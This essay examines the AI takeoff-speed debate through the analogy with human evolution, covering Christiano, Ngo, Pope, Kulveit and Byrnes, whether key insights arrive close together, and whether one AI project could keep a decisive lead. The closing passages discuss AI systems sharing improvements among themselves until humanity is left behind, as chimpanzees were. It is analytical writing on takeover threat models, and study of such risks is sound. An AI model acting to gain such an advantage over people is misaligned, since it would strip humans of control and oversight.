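The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also compares selection with researchers, but he thinks they differ crucially in what they optimize for. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, quotes his 2018 argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that chimpanzees' ancestors gained little from designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so selection did little to improve those abilities. It would therefore not be surprising if simple changes made a chimpanzee much better at them. Once these abilities became advantageous in the hominin line, they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast,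 are always trying to build useful systems, so he expects usefulness to improve fairly steadily.

Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even when that knowledge makes their group much more powerful. Hominins could therefore go a long time with little improvement in their ability to pass on knowledge, even though it later let them dominate the planet.

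Suppose a mutation for learning from others gives its carriers 0.1% more children while there is little worth learning, and 3% more once there is a lot. According to the formulas for how gene variants spread, such mutations become thirty times as likely to survive, and each one spreads thirty times as fast. Culture would seem to start growing rapidly, although no mutation had improved anyone's thinking more than earlier ones did.

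Whether progress looks abrupt also depends on what we plot. Engineers made the first practical LEDs around 1960, but for decades LEDs were too dim to light a room. From the 1990s they improved very quickly. A graph of LED efficiency rises sharply, but a graph of the best lamp available is much smoother, because LEDs were still worse than other lamps for most of that rise. Christiano claims that human evolution resembles the first graph and that AI will resemble the second.

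Christiano (2018) gives a more general reason for expecting this in *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first, and that an AI slightly short of the most powerful kind would already transform the world. His "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards, with the world economy doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated *Takeoff speeds* directly in September 2021.

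The hominin record fits a change in selection pressures quite well. *Australopithecus* had a nearly ape-sized brain for about two million years before brains began to grow. The bacteria that evolved the ability to eat citrate also show that a mutation can be useless under one set of conditions and valuable under another. But nobody has identified what changed for hominins, or when. Christiano doesn't need to identify it, because he is only trying to show that the human jump has an explanation that wouldn't apply to AI.

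### Can AI developers miss something too?

Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims and doubts both. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If the two claims were independent, the argument would have a 15% chance of being right. Ngo calls these numbers very rough and says writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

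On the first claim, he considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture:

- It may be of little use to a species without human-level thinking and social skills (40%).
- It may be useful, but selection may not directly favour it (45%).
- It may be too complex for such a species to evolve (15%).

Only the second clearly supports Christiano. The first could produce a jump even if selection had always favoured culture, because a small improvement in copying can take a species past the threshold at which culture becomes worth having. AI systems could reach a similar threshold no matter how steadily their developers pursue usefulness.

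Ngo also sees a problem with the second explanation. Chimpanzees help each other in some ways, and such behaviour can start among relatives and spread. It is odd that a simple form of culture did not start the same way if it would have been even more useful. He still gives this explanation the most weight, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills would work.

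His doubts about AI developers seem stronger to me than his doubts about apes would suggest.

 

Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the networks' limits, in 1969. Ngo suspects that no one who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted how much could come from culture.

Some insights help more as computing power grows, so the longer researchers miss one, the more performance they lose and the bigger the jump when they find it. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computing power, so the improvement would have been far more abrupt if everyone had overlooked the transformer until training runs were much larger.

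Ngo also worries that developers can't always train for what they want. They train for what they can measure and hope the rest follows, so training may neglect an important ability, much as natural selection did. Developers have arguably changed what they train for once already, when they went from mostly training language models to predict text to rewarding them heavily for solving problems. The pace of improvement nearly doubled at around that time.

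A doubling of pace is noticeable but far smaller than the change in hominins. It suggests that Christiano was wrong to rule out changes of target in AI, but right that developers who want useful products don't stray very far from usefulness. One reason for this, which Ngo mentions in a footnote, is that people can fill in for whatever an AI does badly, so a system with uneven abilities can still earn money, whereas an animal has to manage everything itself to survive.

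### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares training a model with what one animal learns in its lifetime. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Human culture partly removed this limit. Pope thinks this explains the whole jump in human capabilities, and that nothing similar can happen in AI because training has no such limit to remove.

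He estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion updates, while selection makes one update to the species' genes in that time. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The calculation treats all updates as equally valuable, which they surely aren't, since many record only passing details such as where someone left a spear. But even under a much less generous estimate, culture would advance far faster than genetic evolution.

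AI developers put most of their computation into one large model, rather than training millions of small models and then deleting everything they learned. Each new model usually starts from scratch, but it uses far more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so inheriting everything they learned would be worth about that much extra computation. Human generations, by contrast, each have roughly the same amount of time to learn, so a hundred generations of perfectly preserved learning could be worth up to a hundred lifetimes.

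Pope says people became so versatile by widening what each generation could learn from, not through a small modification to the brain. If he is right, the human jump came from content rather than architecture, which would undermine the second premise as well as the third.

Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, since AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new data that give them new abilities. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and thinks people can study both in existing systems. He objects to treating human evolution as evidence for a fast takeoff. In a reply to *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he also rejected attempts to keep using the analogy for other aspects of AI development.

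### Did culture really remove a limit?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, answered Pope in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. He calls Pope's account of evolution something between speculative and wrong, because animals pass on what they have learned or built in many ways. Parents teach, offspring imitate, mothers influence their young through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex. He asks why, if passing on learning was so valuable and animals already had the means, they had not already gained this large benefit.

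Mirror neurons are weak evidence, because having them does not make an animal a good imitator. Capuchin monkeys learned very little from one another in the puzzle-box experiment. Pope could also accept that animals pass on some learning, if the amount soon levels off. Each generation would then start with the same small advantage beyond what its genes provide, while human knowledge could keep growing.

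Kulveit's better point is that being able to pass on a lot of information is different from having something worth passing on. He imagines a world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits gains magical powers. People there could have excellent memories for ages and gain nothing until somebody found the string by chance. Fire, symbolic language or trade between specialists might have been a similar discovery for hominins. Such a discovery would make progress sudden even if their ability to copy each other had hardly changed.

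He also warns against inferring original causes from the traits of modern people. Children today are exceptionally good at absorbing culture, but they descend from some ten thousand generations who lived with culture and adapted to it, so this ability may be a result of culture rather than its original cause. Similarly, the harmlessness of chihuahuas is not evidence that their wolf ancestors were unusually harmless.

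A commenter on Kulveit's post thinks farming, which began independently in about six places, is a better candidate for the sharp turn than the origin of our species. The populations that began farming had lived far apart for thousands of years, so a new mutation or a better brain probably didn't cause this later acceleration.

Kulveit concludes that the human case is too poorly understood to support Pope's confidence. He also doubts the claim that AI training wastes little. When people explained something new to GPT-4, it didn't retain the information in the next conversation. Products that save notes between conversations now help, but a model's parameters still don't normally change as it works. In this respect, the model resembles an animal whose learning dies with it. If developers found a good way for millions of working copies to pool what they learn, the effect might resemble the arrival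 of culture more closely than Pope expects.

One reply to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argued that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without new data from outside. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also kept improving as it played against itself. The best language models of 2023 could not improve without outside data in this way, but reinforcement learning has since given language models some of that ability.

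### A jump without the analogy

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that human evolution is "not a great analogy" for the development of AI. But he still expects a jump, to systems that can judge for themselves whether ideas make sense and can therefore go on learning in any field. He doubts that enlarging the language models of early 2025 would be enough, and leaves open whether the jump will take a large algorithmic advance or a smaller change in training, like the one that produced o1.

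In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a small team could go from an unimpressive system to a vastly superhuman one within months or less, using very little computing power. He thinks the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, and that this algorithm must be simple enough for our small genome to specify. Humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to this brain design.

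His argument depends on what the brain can do, not on how quickly selection produced it, so it doesn't rely on the third premise. It also predicts one very large discovery, whereas Yudkowsky guessed about ten. Its weak point is that a short recipe can still be very hard to find. A genome with room for a billion bits allows an enormous number of recipes, and we can't work out from its small size which ones to try. Byrnes grants that highly profitable inventions rarely appear suddenly, long after they became possible, though he cites wheels on suitcases as one exception.

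### Existing, arriving close together, and staying secret

People on both sides often conflate the conclusions that powerful insights exist, that they come close together, and that one project could keep them to itself. The evolutionary evidence bears differently on each.

The claim that a few changes can produce large gains depends least on the analogy between evolution and AI. If a few adjustments to an ape's brain made a human possible, a few adjustments to an AI might also achieve a lot. But the hominin evidence covers only the range from ape to human, and AI systems already surpass people at many tasks. The insights that matter now may lie mostly beyond that range, where there are no evolutionary examples.

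The time between insights depends on how fast the search goes. Selection works at the pace of births and deaths, while research speeds up when people add researchers, computers or AI assistants. The transformer and the first reasoning models came seven years apart. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, the same amount of work would take about eight months. Insights that each take a lot of work could therefore still arrive within months of each other. Hominins couldn't use their intelligence to redesign their neurons, so we can't learn from their history how much AI systems would speed up the research that improves them.

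The third conclusion is where hominins and AI companies differ most.

### Genes stayed put, but methods travel

Yudkowsky explains the difference with an example from economics. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, even though the most advanced countries should pull further ahead if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. China grew faster because it could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees could not catch up with hominins in this way. Viruses can occasionally carry genes between species, but as far as anyone knows, almost none passed from hominins to chimpanzees.

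Even among hominins, the barrier to sharing genes was incomplete. Our ancestors had children with Neanderthals, and many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA. Useful variants could therefore cross between the two groups, yet only one group survived, so some sharing evidently doesn't guarantee that rivals stay evenly matched.

Yudkowsky listed conditions that would favour a single winner in AI. The table shows how several of them apply to the hominin case and to AI in late 2026.

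| Condition that helps the leader | Hominins and chimpanzees | Leading AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't use the leader's improvements | True, because genes could not cross | Mostly false, because the projects use similar designs |
| Rivals don't learn what the improvements are | Made no difference, since chimpanzees couldn't have used them | Partly true, because companies publish little about their best models |
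| There are few competitors | Several hominin species coexisted for much of the time | Several companies are close together |
| Each gain helps to bring the next | Possibly, through culture and stronger selection | Increasingly, as AI takes on more research |

When Yudkowsky wrote, he expected a single winner, mainly because he expected very large returns from self-improvement. But the rapid progress of open-source chess programs, whose developers could freely borrow from each other, had already moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

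Secrecy has since had a fairly good test. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish its training method. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming, and described how to train it. Secrets can also spread when staff change employers, and rivals can learn from a model's answers without seeing its code.

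A rough calculation shows when a delay like that would matter. If software makes training six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a four-month lead gives a company about a 1.8-fold advantage in training efficiency (6 to the power of 1/3), which is useful but hardly decisive. If the leader's AI makes its research ten times as fast while rivals still follow four months behind, the advantage grows to about 390-fold (6 to the power of 10/3). If rivals speed up equally and their delay shrinks to twelve days, it falls back to 1.8-fold. The size of the advantage therefore depends more on whether rivals also get the AI that speeds up research than on how long secrets last.

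Companies have reasons both to share such a system and to withhold it. Yudkowsky compares an ordinary innovation to a Stephen King novel, which earns its author far more when sold to hundreds of thousands of buyers than when kept in a drawer. But a company that could quickly turn a discovery into further discoveries might gain more by keeping it to itself. The physicist Leo Szilard did not immediately tell the world about nuclear chain reactions. Anthropic's decision to withhold details from METR suggests that AI companies already see some of their methods as more valuable if kept secret.

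This copying would not extend to people. Human brains have no "USB ports", as Yudkowsky puts it, so a better learning algorithm could spread to every AI in the world within a day without improving human thinking. Even if no AI project ever gets far ahead of the others, people could end up where chimpanzees did, unable to adopt the improvements they see. The comparison with hominins may fit AI systems and humanity better than it fits one company and its competitors.
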